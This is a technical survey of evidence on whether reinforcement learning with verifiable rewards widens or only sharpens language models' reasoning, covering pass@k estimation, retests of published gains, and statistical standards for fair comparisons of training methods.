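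These results show that reasoning models have improved, but not how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Between 2025 and 2026 the companies also changed their base models, their training data and the computing time their systems spend on each problem, and outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. R1-Zero is much weaker than the systems of 2026, but it is better evidence of the effect of reinforcement learning because DeepSeek produced it from a base model by reinforcement learning alone.

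### Pass@k and its estimator

Even a gain that is certainly real can consist of two different things. The trained model may solve problems that the starting model could not solve at all, or it may solve more reliably what the starting model already solved now and then. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, then for that problem

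pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows p, so it has to be estimated. Making exactly k attempts and checking whether one succeeds gives a very noisy result. The usual method is to make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one.

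Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them contain only wrong answers. The estimate of pass@4 is therefore 1 − 15/70, or 78.6%. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right value on average. Substituting c/n = 2/8 for p in 1 − (1 − p)^4 gives 68.4% here, and that estimator is too low on average.

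A trained model can score higher than its starting model on pass@1 but much lower on pass@256. For example, on a test with two problems, the starting model might solve the first in 5% of attempts and the second in 1%, while the trained model solves the first in 90% and never solves the second.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0 | 96.2 |
| Trained model | 45.0 | 50.0 |

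With 256 attempts, even the 1% problem is 92% certain to fall.

### Where base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with RLVR models released by other groups, including SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero and DAPO, using the same prompt and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RLVR models led at k = 1, sometimes by nearly 30 points, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RLVR version by about 9 points at k = 128. Results were similar for programming and for problems with images.

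Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model sets the limit of what the trained one can do. They also ran their own GRPO training on Qwen2.5-7B. The columns headed "Olympiad" refer to 821 competition problems that they kept out of the training set:

| Training steps | Olympiad pass@1 | Olympiad pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
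|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 barely fell. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on the olympiad problems rose by another 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. That drop looks more like a result of training too long on 2,000 problems than an unavoidable effect of reinforcement learning.

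The paper's results also don't fully support its general statement that base models win at large k. Yue and colleagues trained the same model with six algorithms. At k = 256, all six trained models slightly beat the base model on MATH-500, and three did so on the olympiad problems. These differences are small and could be due to chance, but they don't show that training narrowed the range of problems the model can solve. The base model might still have overtaken the trained models with more attempts.

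A pass@k curve is noisiest at its right-hand end. Yue and colleagues set n equal to the largest k on each curve, so the estimate at that point uses the only possible group of attempts, with no others to average over. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its SimpleRL-Zoo version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. If neither model had the wider reach, the four problems on which they differ would all favor the same model one time in eight by chance. The evidence for the narrowing is therefore its appearance on many benchmarks rather than on any one curve.

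Answer format also contributes to the crossover. The researchers gave the base models no solved examples and noted that these models often formatted their answers badly. If bad formatting spoils two thirds of all attempts, it cuts pass@1 to a third of what it would otherwise be but hardly affects pass@256, because some of the 256 attempts will be formatted correctly. Even if RLVR taught only the format, the base and RLVR curves would start far apart and meet at large k.

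Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled 64 attempts at each problem from the model before reinforcement learning, it solved all 29 at least once. Its average success rate was 23.5% per attempt, too high for most of the successes to be lucky guesses.

Yue and colleagues also argue from perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. The RLVR model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, so they infer that the base model was already likely to produce them. This evidence is weak because the test covered only two AIME problems, and because a long answer can have low perplexity even if it contains one decisive step that the base model would almost never take.

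### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A correct final answer does not prove that the model solved the problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once, and language models guess better than random.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection, and their checks show that guessing can't explain the whole pattern. They removed 12 AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any working, and the curves for the other 18 looked much the same. They also read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The base models also caught up in programming,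 where a lucky guess would have to pass every test.

But reading solutions is error-prone. The paper presents an answer by Qwen2.5-7B as a correct solution to an AIME problem about 900 residents who own up to four kinds of object. The model adds the four totals and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the two errors cancel and it arrives at the right answer, 73. Its method is sound, so one could fairly say that the base model can solve this problem, although this attempt is not a correct solution.

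Wen and colleagues built a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K, where CoT (chain of thought) is the model's written reasoning. It uses the same estimator but counts an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judge each one several times.

They compared DAPO with its base model. On ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, DAPO stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to K = 1,024. The gap was especially large on the 2025 contest, which is newer than the base model. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC'23, because the base model also soon found valid solutions. DAPO showed no improvement on Minerva.

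The result depends on the judge. Random mistakes would matter less than a systematic bias, since occasionally accepting flawed solutions would help the base model, which produces more of them. But the judge, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, might be biased toward the careful, long-winded style that reinforcement learning tends to produce. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and report that the gap remained even when they required all the repeated judgments to be favorable.

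They also give a reason why a reward for answers alone should improve the reasoning. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, β the same probability for flawed reasoning, and p the share of attempts with sound reasoning. In a large group, GRPO then gives these average advantages:

- sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ
- flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With α = 0.9, β = 0.2 and p = 0.3, sound reasoning averages +1.00 and flawed reasoning −0.43. As long as α exceeds β, training favors sound reasoning.

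This holds only on average, because the reward does not depend on the reasoning in any single attempt. In the DAPO reproduction, the model answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly after 180 steps, but a substantial share of those answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

### Losses that hide new solutions

If pass@256 falls during training, the model may still have learned to solve some new problems while losing others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that this is what usually happens. (They are a different group from the two Chen groups in earlier sections.) Their explanation starts from the group of eight answers that RLVR typically samples for each question. If one of the eight is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and

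pass@256 = 1 − (7/8)^256

which is 1 for all practical purposes. Further training on that question can't raise pass@256. It can only concentrate the model on a few favored solutions, which may cost it rare solutions to other problems.

(The true rate could be far below 1/8. A problem with a 1% success rate has an 8% chance of yielding a success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is 92%, so there is sometimes a little left to gain.)

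Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes over the MATH training set. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after five passes would have kept nearly all the gain in pass@1 and avoided most of the loss in pass@256.

Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable after training, but more went from solved to unsolved. Individual cases are weak evidence of a gain, because a model that solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts has a 24% chance of failing 256 times and then succeeding at least once in the next 256, without any training in between. An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives better evidence. When they trained a model only on questions for which all eight sampled answers were wrong, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult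 benchmarks. Such training can only make the sampled wrong answers less probable, which shifts probability to other answers.

Results with few attempts are mixed. An earlier version of the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues gives these differences from the starting model, in points:

| Model and benchmark | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, AIME 2024 | +9.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
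| DeepScaleR, AIME 2025 | +4.4 | +3.6 | +2.2 |
| DeepScaleR, AMC'23 | +6.1 | −1.8 | −1.7 |
| II-Thought, AIME 2024 | +2.5 | −3.5 | −3.6 |
| s1.1-7B (SFT), AIME 2024 | +5.7 | +10.9 | +13.5 |

That version concludes that variety is not consistently lost and that pass@k falls only where pass@1 also falls. The third and fourth rows contradict the second claim. DeepScaleR's lead shrinks as k grows on all three benchmarks, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' results, while the SFT model's lead grows on AIME 2024. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a distilled model stayed above its base model throughout.

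### Does longer training extend the limit?

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposite case, that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the boundaries of reasoning. According to Wen and colleagues' summary, it argues that earlier experiments covered a single subject and stopped before the model had begun to explore. *ProRL* reports new reasoning patterns after training, but also some loss on pass@k. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides with a two-stage theory, in which early training exploits known solutions and may narrow a model's range, while prolonged training explores and can widen it.

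In the experiments by Yue and by Chen, the range kept shrinking as training went on, which doesn't fit this sequence. But both groups trained repeatedly on a limited set of mathematics problems, so the variety of problems may matter more than the number of training steps.

ProRL's model, Nemotron-RR, beat the small R1 distillation by almost 20 points in the retest, so its gain in pass@1 is well established, but the claim that it can solve a wider range of problems is not. For *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) collected competition problems that open models fail to solve in 1,024 attempts. Starting from 53,682 candidates, they removed ambiguous questions and those that a 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation solved within 16 attempts, sampled from the rest, and kept only problems for which a much stronger model could confirm the published answer. The final set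 has 181 problems that at least one tested model failed, including 41 that no base model on the list solved.

On a benchmark like this, a trained model shows a gain in reach if it solves any problem that its starting model didn't. Nemotron-RR and DeepScaleR both did poorly even with 1,024 attempts. The full set is slightly biased against them because their failures helped decide which problems were included, but the 41 problems don't have this flaw. DeepScaleR was probably even trained on some of the problems, since many come from the data set of the same name. It may have learned nothing from them because every sampled answer was wrong, which left GRPO with nothing to reinforce.

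The test results are mixed. Wen and colleagues cite another RLVR model, AceReason-Nemotron. Its developers reported significant gains in pass@K up to K = 1,024 and a lasting lead on recent programming problems.

### Teaching the model where it always fails

If a model never solves a problem, a few worked solutions might give reinforcement learning something to reward. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, do this in three rounds:

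1. The model makes 256 attempts at each training problem, which sorts the problems by difficulty.
2. A stronger model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model rarely or never solves, and the researchers fine-tune the model on them.
3. GRPO training follows, on a range of problems chosen to be hard but not hopeless.

Across five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The number of test problems still unsolved after 256 attempts, summed over the models, fell from 538 to 350. The trained models solved 226 of the original 538 but failed 38 that the starting models had solved.

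The starting scores cast doubt on what these numbers mean. Qwen2.5-7B starts at 17.7% on MATH-500, compared with 59.7% in the Hochlehnert retest. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that Wen and colleagues relied on to judge proofs starts at 15.2% on MATH-500 and zero on AIME 2024. Scores this low suggest that the test cut off answers or failed to extract them. If answers were cut off, a model that learned to finish before the cutoff would appear to solve new problems. The paper also reports two different pass@1 scores on MATH-500 for the trained Qwen2.5-7B, 63.9% and 46.1%.

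Even if the gains are real, they don't show what reinforcement learning can do alone, because the teacher's solutions may have supplied the new methods. Training on only those solutions would help separate their effect from that of reinforcement learning, but Cai and colleagues compare only the starting model, ordinary RLVR and the full curriculum. The curriculum is still a sensible idea, and it fits the finding that distilled models can solve problems their base models couldn't.

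### Why a better first answer matters

Even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right that RLVR only makes a model produce solutions it could already find more often, that would still be a large practical gain, because a person who asks a model a question usually gets one answer. If the model is right in 5% of attempts, 256 attempts will almost certainly include a correct answer, but somebody has to pick it out from about 240 wrong ones. A model that is right in 75% of attempts will usually give the user a correct answer the first time.

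Reliability matters even more when a task has many steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 60% of the time and one failure ruins the result, the task succeeds in 0.6% of attempts. Raising each step to 95% brings the task to 60%. The untrained model could already do the task, but too rarely for most uses. At a low enough success rate, the distinction between a new ability and a more reliable old one stops being useful, since a model that samples at random can produce any text with some tiny probability.

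There is plenty of room for this kind of improvement. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the best algorithm reached a pass@1 of 28.1% on the unseen olympiad problems, 41 points below the base model's pass@256.

Where a program can check the answers, as with software tests or formal proofs, a user can achieve the pass@k rate by generating k answers and keeping one that passes. The main difference between models is then how much computation each needs per correct answer. A model with a 5% success rate needs 20 attempts on average for each success, while a trained model with a 75% rate needs 1.3. If the trained model's answers are ten times as long, most of that saving disappears.

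### The same sampling budget for both models

Without a checker, the simplest way to use several attempts is majority voting, where the model answers the question several times and the most common answer is chosen. This requires no training, so a training method that uses a lot of computing time ought to beat it.

Voting, like training for confidence, helps only where the model's most common answer is right. If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all different, the right answer wins a vote among 16 answers whenever it appears at least twice, which happens 99.7% of the time.

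DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rises from 77.9% to 86.7% with voting. Comparing the score with voting to the base model's single-attempt score would add almost nine points to the gain, so the base model should be scored with the same number of votes.

An equal-budget comparison would match the total number of tokens, not just the number of votes, because reinforcement learning often makes answers longer. If a trained model writes 8,000 tokens per answer and the starting model writes 1,000, the starting model can vote eight times with the tokens the trained model uses for one answer. The comparison would also let the trained model vote if the budget covers more than one of its answers.

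Voting would probably recover a good part of the usual gain on familiar mathematics, since the majority reward in *Mirage or Method?* worked almost as well on MATH-500 as the reward for correct answers. It would probably recover very little on the SynLogic puzzles, where the majority reward barely helped.

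## What a fair comparison requires

Matching the sampling budget removes one unfair advantage of a trained model. Earlier sections covered others, such as a badly prompted baseline, a lucky seed and leaked test problems. A fair comparison has to address all of them, and researchers have to make most of the decisions before training. Once they have seen the test scores, they can hardly choose a checkpoint, benchmark or number of runs without favoring the result they hoped for.

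### The protocol

A researcher who wants to show that a new training method works would go through these steps in order:

1. Write down the claim and the smallest gain that would matter, because the size of the experiment depends on both.
2. Choose the strongest cheap baselines, namely the starting model with solved examples in its prompt, the developer's instruct model and a well-tuned SFT model. Users could have had some gains over the bare starting model without the new method.
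3. Tune both sides equally, with the same number of trial runs and on problems outside the test, since tuning alone can put either method ahead.
4. Match the training budget (questions, sampled answers and computing time) and the sampling budget during testing, so that extra computing can't produce the gain.
5. Use starting models from at least two families and include problems newer than all of them, because some gains appear only in Qwen models or only on leaked problems.
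6. Fix the rule for choosing a checkpoint in advance, so that nobody can pick the luckiest one.
7. Calculate how many questions, answers per question and training runs the claim needs, because a study that is too small can neither confirm a gain nor rule one out.

The wording of a claim determines what the researchers have to repeat. If they claim that a model beats its starting model on AIME 2024, they only need to collect more answers per problem, because the claim covers two finished models and 30 problems. If they claim that it is better at competition mathematics in general, they also need many more problems. If they claim that a method trains better models than GRPO, they have to repeat the training as well.

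It is hard to predict which simple baseline will be strongest. In an earlier version of the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct beat all three RLVR models trained from the same base model on MATH-500, but on AIME 2024 it scored only 15.7%, less than the base model's 20.7%. Testing both the instruct model and the base model takes very little compute, since neither needs any training. A paper that proposes a new reward should also include runs with random rewards, for the reasons given earlier.

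The rule for choosing a checkpoint can be simple. *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains agents to do machine learning tasks, always tests the checkpoint from the hundredth and final update. It also gives both methods the same evaluation seeds, sampling settings and budgets.

### Sizing an experiment for a 3-point gain

Suppose a group believes that its new algorithm beats GRPO by 3 points on competition mathematics, with both methods near 50% accuracy. Miller calculates that detecting a similar difference between two finished models, whose scores have no prediction noise, requires 969 questions. Correcting an error in his variance lowers this to 727. He suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

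A claim about training methods has to include the variation between training runs. With R runs per method, n questions and K answers per question from each trained model, the standard error of the difference is given by

SE² = 2σ²/R + ω²/n + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/(nKR)

where σ is the standard deviation between training runs and the other symbols are those of Miller's power formula. For 80% power, the standard error can be at most 3/2.8, or 1.07 points, so SE² can be at most 1.15.

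The group then needs values for the noise. At 50% accuracy, a single answer has a variance of 50², or 2,500 squared points. By Wang's rule of thumb, a paired comparison with one answer per question has about the same total variance. If the standard deviation of the data noise is half that of the prediction noise, ω² is 500 and σ_A² + σ_B² is 2,000.

The value of σ is harder to guess. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), on reinforcement learning for programming, reports standard deviations of 0.5 points or less between seeds for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. In *DAGent* (2026), which trains research agents with 8 billion parameters, they stay below 1.6 for the main method. Verma measured about 5. These are the training runs needed per method with four answers per question:

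| Standard deviation between runs | 500 questions | 1,000 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 21 | 4 | 3 |
| 1.5 points | 38 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 points | 345 | 78 | 56 |

If a benchmark has fewer than 436 questions, no number of runs is enough, because data noise alone exceeds the limit. AIME has only 30 problems, so it can't support a general claim about a 3-point gain.

With 1,000 questions and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the group needs eight runs per method. Ten is safer, because the group has to estimate the standard deviation from the same runs. With ten runs, the three terms in the formula are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, which add up to 1, so the standard error is 1 point. A measured gain of 3 points would have a 95% interval of about 1 to 5 points.

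| Part of the experiment | Training runs |
|---|---|
| Tuning, 5 runs for each method | 10 |
| Final runs, 10 for each method | 20 |
| The same again with a second model family | 30 |
| Total | 60 |

The 40 final models would write 160,000 test answers. At the $42 that Dang and Ngo spent on a run, the 60 training runs would cost about $2,500. If each run were as large as the DAPO reproduction, which used 32 graphics cards for over two weeks, all 60 would take more than two years on the same cards.

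Finding 1,000 suitable questions may be harder than paying for the runs, since a new contest typically adds only a few dozen. The group could generate problems or draw them from recent research papers, as MathArena does, and use the newest contests as a separate check. Results on generated problems support a claim about competition mathematics only if those problems are similar enough to contest problems.

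### Intervals for paired results

The analysis should keep the results paired by question, averaging each method's results on a question over all its runs and subtracting one average from the other. The spread of these differences gives the uncertainty from the questions, and the spread of the scores across runs gives the uncertainty from training. Adding the two variances counts a little prediction noise twice, which makes the interval slightly too wide.

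With few runs, 1.96 standard errors are not enough for a 95% interval, because the estimate of the spread is uncertain. Student's t distribution gives a multiplier of 2.26 for ten paired runs and 4.30 for three. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) uses the t distribution for its three seeds and does not count bootstrap samples from one checkpoint as extra training runs.

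The multiplier makes a large difference to the Cue-GRPO result. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* reports that Cue-GRPO led GRPO on pass@256 by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points at its three seeds. With a multiplier of 1.96, the interval for the average lead would run from 2.2 to 4.6 points. With the correct multiplier, it runs from 0.8 to 6.0, which still excludes zero but is more than twice as wide. Both intervals apply only to these AIME problems.

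The t distribution assumes that the differences follow a bell curve. Mao and colleagues avoid this assumption with a permutation test. If neither method is better, each seed's difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so they try every combination of signs and count how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. But three seeds allow only eight combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference) is 2/8, or 25%. A p-value below 5% requires at least six seeds.

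Testing on many benchmarks doesn't make up for having few training runs. *LIFE-VLR* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to reason about images, with three seeds and nine benchmarks, and finds a gain in 25 of the 27 comparisons. But all 27 come from three pairs of trained models, so one lucky training run can produce up to nine favorable results. The paper takes its main results from one seed and sensibly averages the other two separately, as replications. Those averages favor the new method on all nine benchmarks.

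### Correcting for many comparisons

A paper that makes four independent comparisons, none with a real difference behind it, has an 18.5% chance of finding at least one below the 5% level. The Swedish statistician Sture Holm published a correction in 1979 that keeps this chance at or below 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, stopping at the first failure. For example:

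| Comparison | p-value | Limit | Significant? | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.0125 | yes | 0.016 |
| B | 0.015 | 0.0167 | yes | 0.045 |
| C | 0.030 | 0.025 | no | 0.060 |
| D | 0.040 | 0.05 | no | 0.060 |

Comparison D fails even though its p-value is below its own limit, because the procedure stops at C. Each adjusted p-value is the larger of two numbers: the original p-value times the number of comparisons remaining, including the current one, and the previous adjusted p-value. A reader can compare it directly with 0.05. The simpler correction used earlier, which multiplies every p-value by the total number of comparisons, would have kept only A.

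A correction for multiple comparisons has to include those that the paper doesn't highlight. Mao and colleagues apply Holm's correction within seven groups of tests, and again to all 290 tests together. They note that even this doesn't cover their earlier choices of protocol and hypotheses.

### Claims of no difference

A nonsignificant result is not evidence that two models are equally good. In the retest, Open-RS3 scored 1.0 point higher than its starting model on AIME 2024, and Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the Open-RS models as showing no significant improvement. Counting only prediction noise, the 95% interval for the difference is about −3 to +5 points. The retest therefore rules out the published gain of nearly 18 points, but not a gain of 4 points.

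To claim that two methods perform equally well, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant, and run two one-sided tests, one to reject a difference above the margin and one to reject a difference below minus the margin. At the 5% level, both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

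*The Illusion of Diversity* reports that its method, VEPO, led a rival called AEPO by 0.4 points on pass@32, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 1.1. The 90% interval is about −0.2 to 1.0, so the two methods are equivalent with a margin of 1.5 points but not with one of 0.5. With a margin of 1, the answer depends on rounding. Researchers therefore have to choose the margin before seeing the result. The paper claims only that VEPO is competitive, which is fair.

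Some of the disappointing results in the DataFlex-RL experiment are still informative. The 95% intervals for the difffilter and diffband policies lie entirely within 1 point of zero, so both are practically equivalent to plain GRPO for anyone who considers 1 point unimportant. The interval for the per policy is much wider, so the experiment doesn't settle whether that policy is also equivalent.

### What evalci automates

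Most of these calculations are decades old, but researchers have had to assemble them from general statistics packages. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that works directly on evaluation results. The user supplies a table with one row per answer, listing the question, the model and the score. The library can also read output from lm-evaluation-harness and HELM, two common evaluation programs.

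It uses this table to calculate Wilson and bootstrap intervals and to run paired permutation tests and McNemar's test. It can also compare every pair of models with Holm's correction, resample whole clusters when there are several answers per question, and estimate how many questions are needed to detect a given gain. A single command produces a sentence with the difference, its interval, the p-value and the number of questions. Chandrahas checked the results against an established statistics package and, for small samples, against a full enumeration of the possibilities.

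As a demonstration, Chandrahas reanalyzed published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 possible pairs. That count is probably too high, and he calls it an upper bound. He had to use an unpaired test because the models' answers to individual questions weren't public. Each of the three gaps is 2.2 to 2.4 standard errors by the unpaired formula, so a paired test could well have found all three significant.

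None of the library's six main functions tests for equivalence, though a user can judge it from the interval. None of them accounts for variation between training runs either, so a researcher who compares one model per method will get a precise interval for the difference between those two models, not between the methods. The library also can't detect whether someone tested the baseline with a bad prompt.

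### Two published standards compared

Hochlehnert and colleagues and Tu and colleagues both propose rules for reporting reasoning gains. They agree on long enough answer limits or matched stopping rules, on measures of uncertainty and on publishing enough detail for others to repeat the test. Otherwise they emphasize different things:

| | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
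| Repetition | at least 10 evaluation seeds on small benchmarks, 30 in the final version | at least 3 seeds |
| Temperature and top-p | the best values for each model | the same for both models |
| Number of attempts | no separate rule | equal, with accuracy plotted against k |
| Leaked problems | no separate rule | an audit and at least one clean benchmark |
| Unanswered questions and confidence | no separate rule | both reported with every accuracy figure |
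| Software and hardware | a shared container on public machines | no separate rule |

The two standards conflict on temperature. Each model's temperature could instead be tuned on problems outside the test set, with the same number of settings tried for each model. This would avoid both a shared temperature that suits some models poorly and temperatures chosen by test score.

Tu and colleagues set a stricter rule about budgets, which prevents comparing the trained model's pass@k with the baseline's pass@1. Plotting results over many values of k also shows whether the trained model's lead disappears with more attempts. Plotting accuracy against total tokens would be fairer still, because trained models often write longer answers.

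Their rule on unanswered questions comes from tests of factual knowledge, where a model can raise its score by guessing instead of saying that it doesn't know. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, and the R1 distillation of the same size left 76. On the questions that both attempted, their accuracy was nearly the same (17.4% and 17.5%). Tu and colleagues count such effects as part of what they call the "RLVR tax", but the distilled model was trained with SFT. A further model trained with reinforcement learning left 63 unanswered, so SFT accounts for nearly all of the drop. The rule makes sense for factual questions whichever training caused the change. It matters less on AIME, where wrong answers aren't penalized.

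Neither standard clearly requires repeated training. Tu and colleagues set a minimum of three seeds, which could refer to training, but the work they cite for it is about repeated testing. A paper could follow both standards and still attribute a gain to a new algorithm when it came from one lucky training run.

Tu and colleagues also ran their own retest, with 32 attempts per problem, which provides a useful check on the earlier one. On AIME 2024, where they measured 31.2% for the small R1 distillation, the results were:

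| Model | Published score | Tu retest | Lead over the distillation | Lead in the Hochlehnert retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 30.9 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 31.5 | 0.3 | 6.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 38.5 | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| Nemotron-RR | 48.1 | 45.6 | 14.4 | 19.6 |

DeepScaleR's gain remains, Open-RS3 again shows no gain, and the evidence for STILL-3's gain is weaker. Tu and colleagues list 14 comparisons, covering seven models and several benchmarks. The published score was higher in eight of them and lower in six. On AIME 2024, however, it was higher for six of the seven models.

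Standardized tests can also disagree. DAPO averaged 51.6% on AIME 2024 over 32 runs in this retest and 43.0% over ten runs in the other. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, so some difference between the setups must matter. A comparison is safest when it tests both models in the same setup, whichever standard that setup follows.

### The cost objection

Many researchers say that they can't afford to repeat their training runs. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more briefly, justifies its lack of error bars by saying that language model experiments are too expensive to run many times. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) cites a "limited computing and financial budget" and adds that its evaluation resembles that of earlier influential work. Expense is often a real constraint, but resemblance to earlier work is a weak justification,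 because a good deal of influential work in this field has not held up well when retested.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on how much training runs vary, and 5 points of variation seems to be far above what many recent projects find. A larger test set also reduces the number of runs needed. In the design above, going from 500 to 1,000 questions cuts it from 38 per method to eight, and answering 500 more questions usually takes much less compute than 30 training runs. Adding questions beyond 1,000 saves fewer runs, because most of the remaining noise then comes from variation between runs.

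Sampling more answers per question helps mainly when there are few models. For two finished models and 1,000 questions, going from one answer per question to 16 lowers the standard error from 1.6 to 0.8 points. With ten runs per method, the extra answers hardly matter because the runs already provide ten answers to each question.

Researchers who can do only one training run can make the weaker claim that one released model beats another, which doesn't require repeated training. Researchers can also weaken a claim about methods by limiting it to the questions they tested. In the design above, this removes the data noise and reduces the number of runs from eight to five.

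Some effects are so large that one run is enough to show them. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) trained a language model tutor once under each condition and found that its behavior collapsed in every case tested, including 200 outside the training data. The paper states that it can't distinguish small differences between conditions from chance, and that its main finding doesn't depend on them. It also releases the trained weights so others can check the analysis without repeating the training.

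Releasing checkpoints and models' answers to individual questions is probably the easiest improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues could retest dozens of models only because the developers had published them. Published answers let anyone run a paired test, which Chandrahas couldn't do for MMLU. Checkpoints and answers don't show what a second training run would have produced, but another group can do one later.

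*Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses another substitute for repeated runs. It runs each experiment once but checks for the same trend across several model sizes and training setups. A worthless method with an even chance of winning in each of six independent settings would win all six only once in 64 times. This check works only if the researchers report every setting they tried.

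Many groups could also divide their computing budget differently. Instead of training ten variants of its method once each, a group could train the main method five times and the baseline five times. This would reveal less about which component matters, but the main result would be much more reliable.

### What conferences require and papers report

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has mild reporting requirements. It rejects 2026 submissions without review if they omit a checklist, which asks about error bars or other information on statistical significance. Authors may answer "no" with a proper justification, and this is generally not a reason for rejection. The instructions give the example that error bars would take too much computing. Another item asks whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for instance on failed attempts.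 An honest answer could reveal a lot about how selectively the results were reported.

Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, objects to the "statistics creep" by which the checklist item on error bars grew from a single line in 2021 into a longer set of demands from 2023. He considers the original question reasonable, because it is useful to know whether a randomized method gives stable results. His complaint is partly justified, since an error bar of the wrong kind can satisfy the checklist and still mislead the reader. The 2026 checklist at least includes an instruction to state which source of variation the error bars cover.

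For its 2027 meeting, ICLR, another leading conference, requires a statement on AI use but only recommends a reproducibility statement. Its author guidelines encourage researchers to submit code but don't mention seeds or error bars.

Nobody seems to have counted how many reasoning papers repeat their training runs. The nearest figure is from graph machine learning, where the share of papers reporting standard deviations rose from 36.4% in 2017 to roughly 80% in 2022 and has stayed there, according to *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026). The share includes only papers that give standard deviations for more than 30% of their results. It is probably lower for reasoning papers, because language models usually cost far more to train than graph models.

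Three training seeds is a common choice among the 2026 papers discussed here. *MLToolBench*, *DAGent*, *LIFE-VLR* and *The Illusion of Diversity* all use three, while DataFlex-RL is unusual in using 12. Three seeds can be enough to show a large effect. In *MLToolBench*, every run of the new method beat every run of the standard one, with an average lead of 20.8 points on familiar tasks and 5.0 on unfamiliar ones. Three runs are enough to show a 3-point gain only if the runs vary little and the test is large.

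Researchers also have limited incentives to publish careful retests. NeurIPS has a separate category for negative results, but its reviewing guidelines require the finding to be surprising and to change how people approach an important question. A well-run experiment in which a little-known method fails to beat GRPO would probably not qualify.
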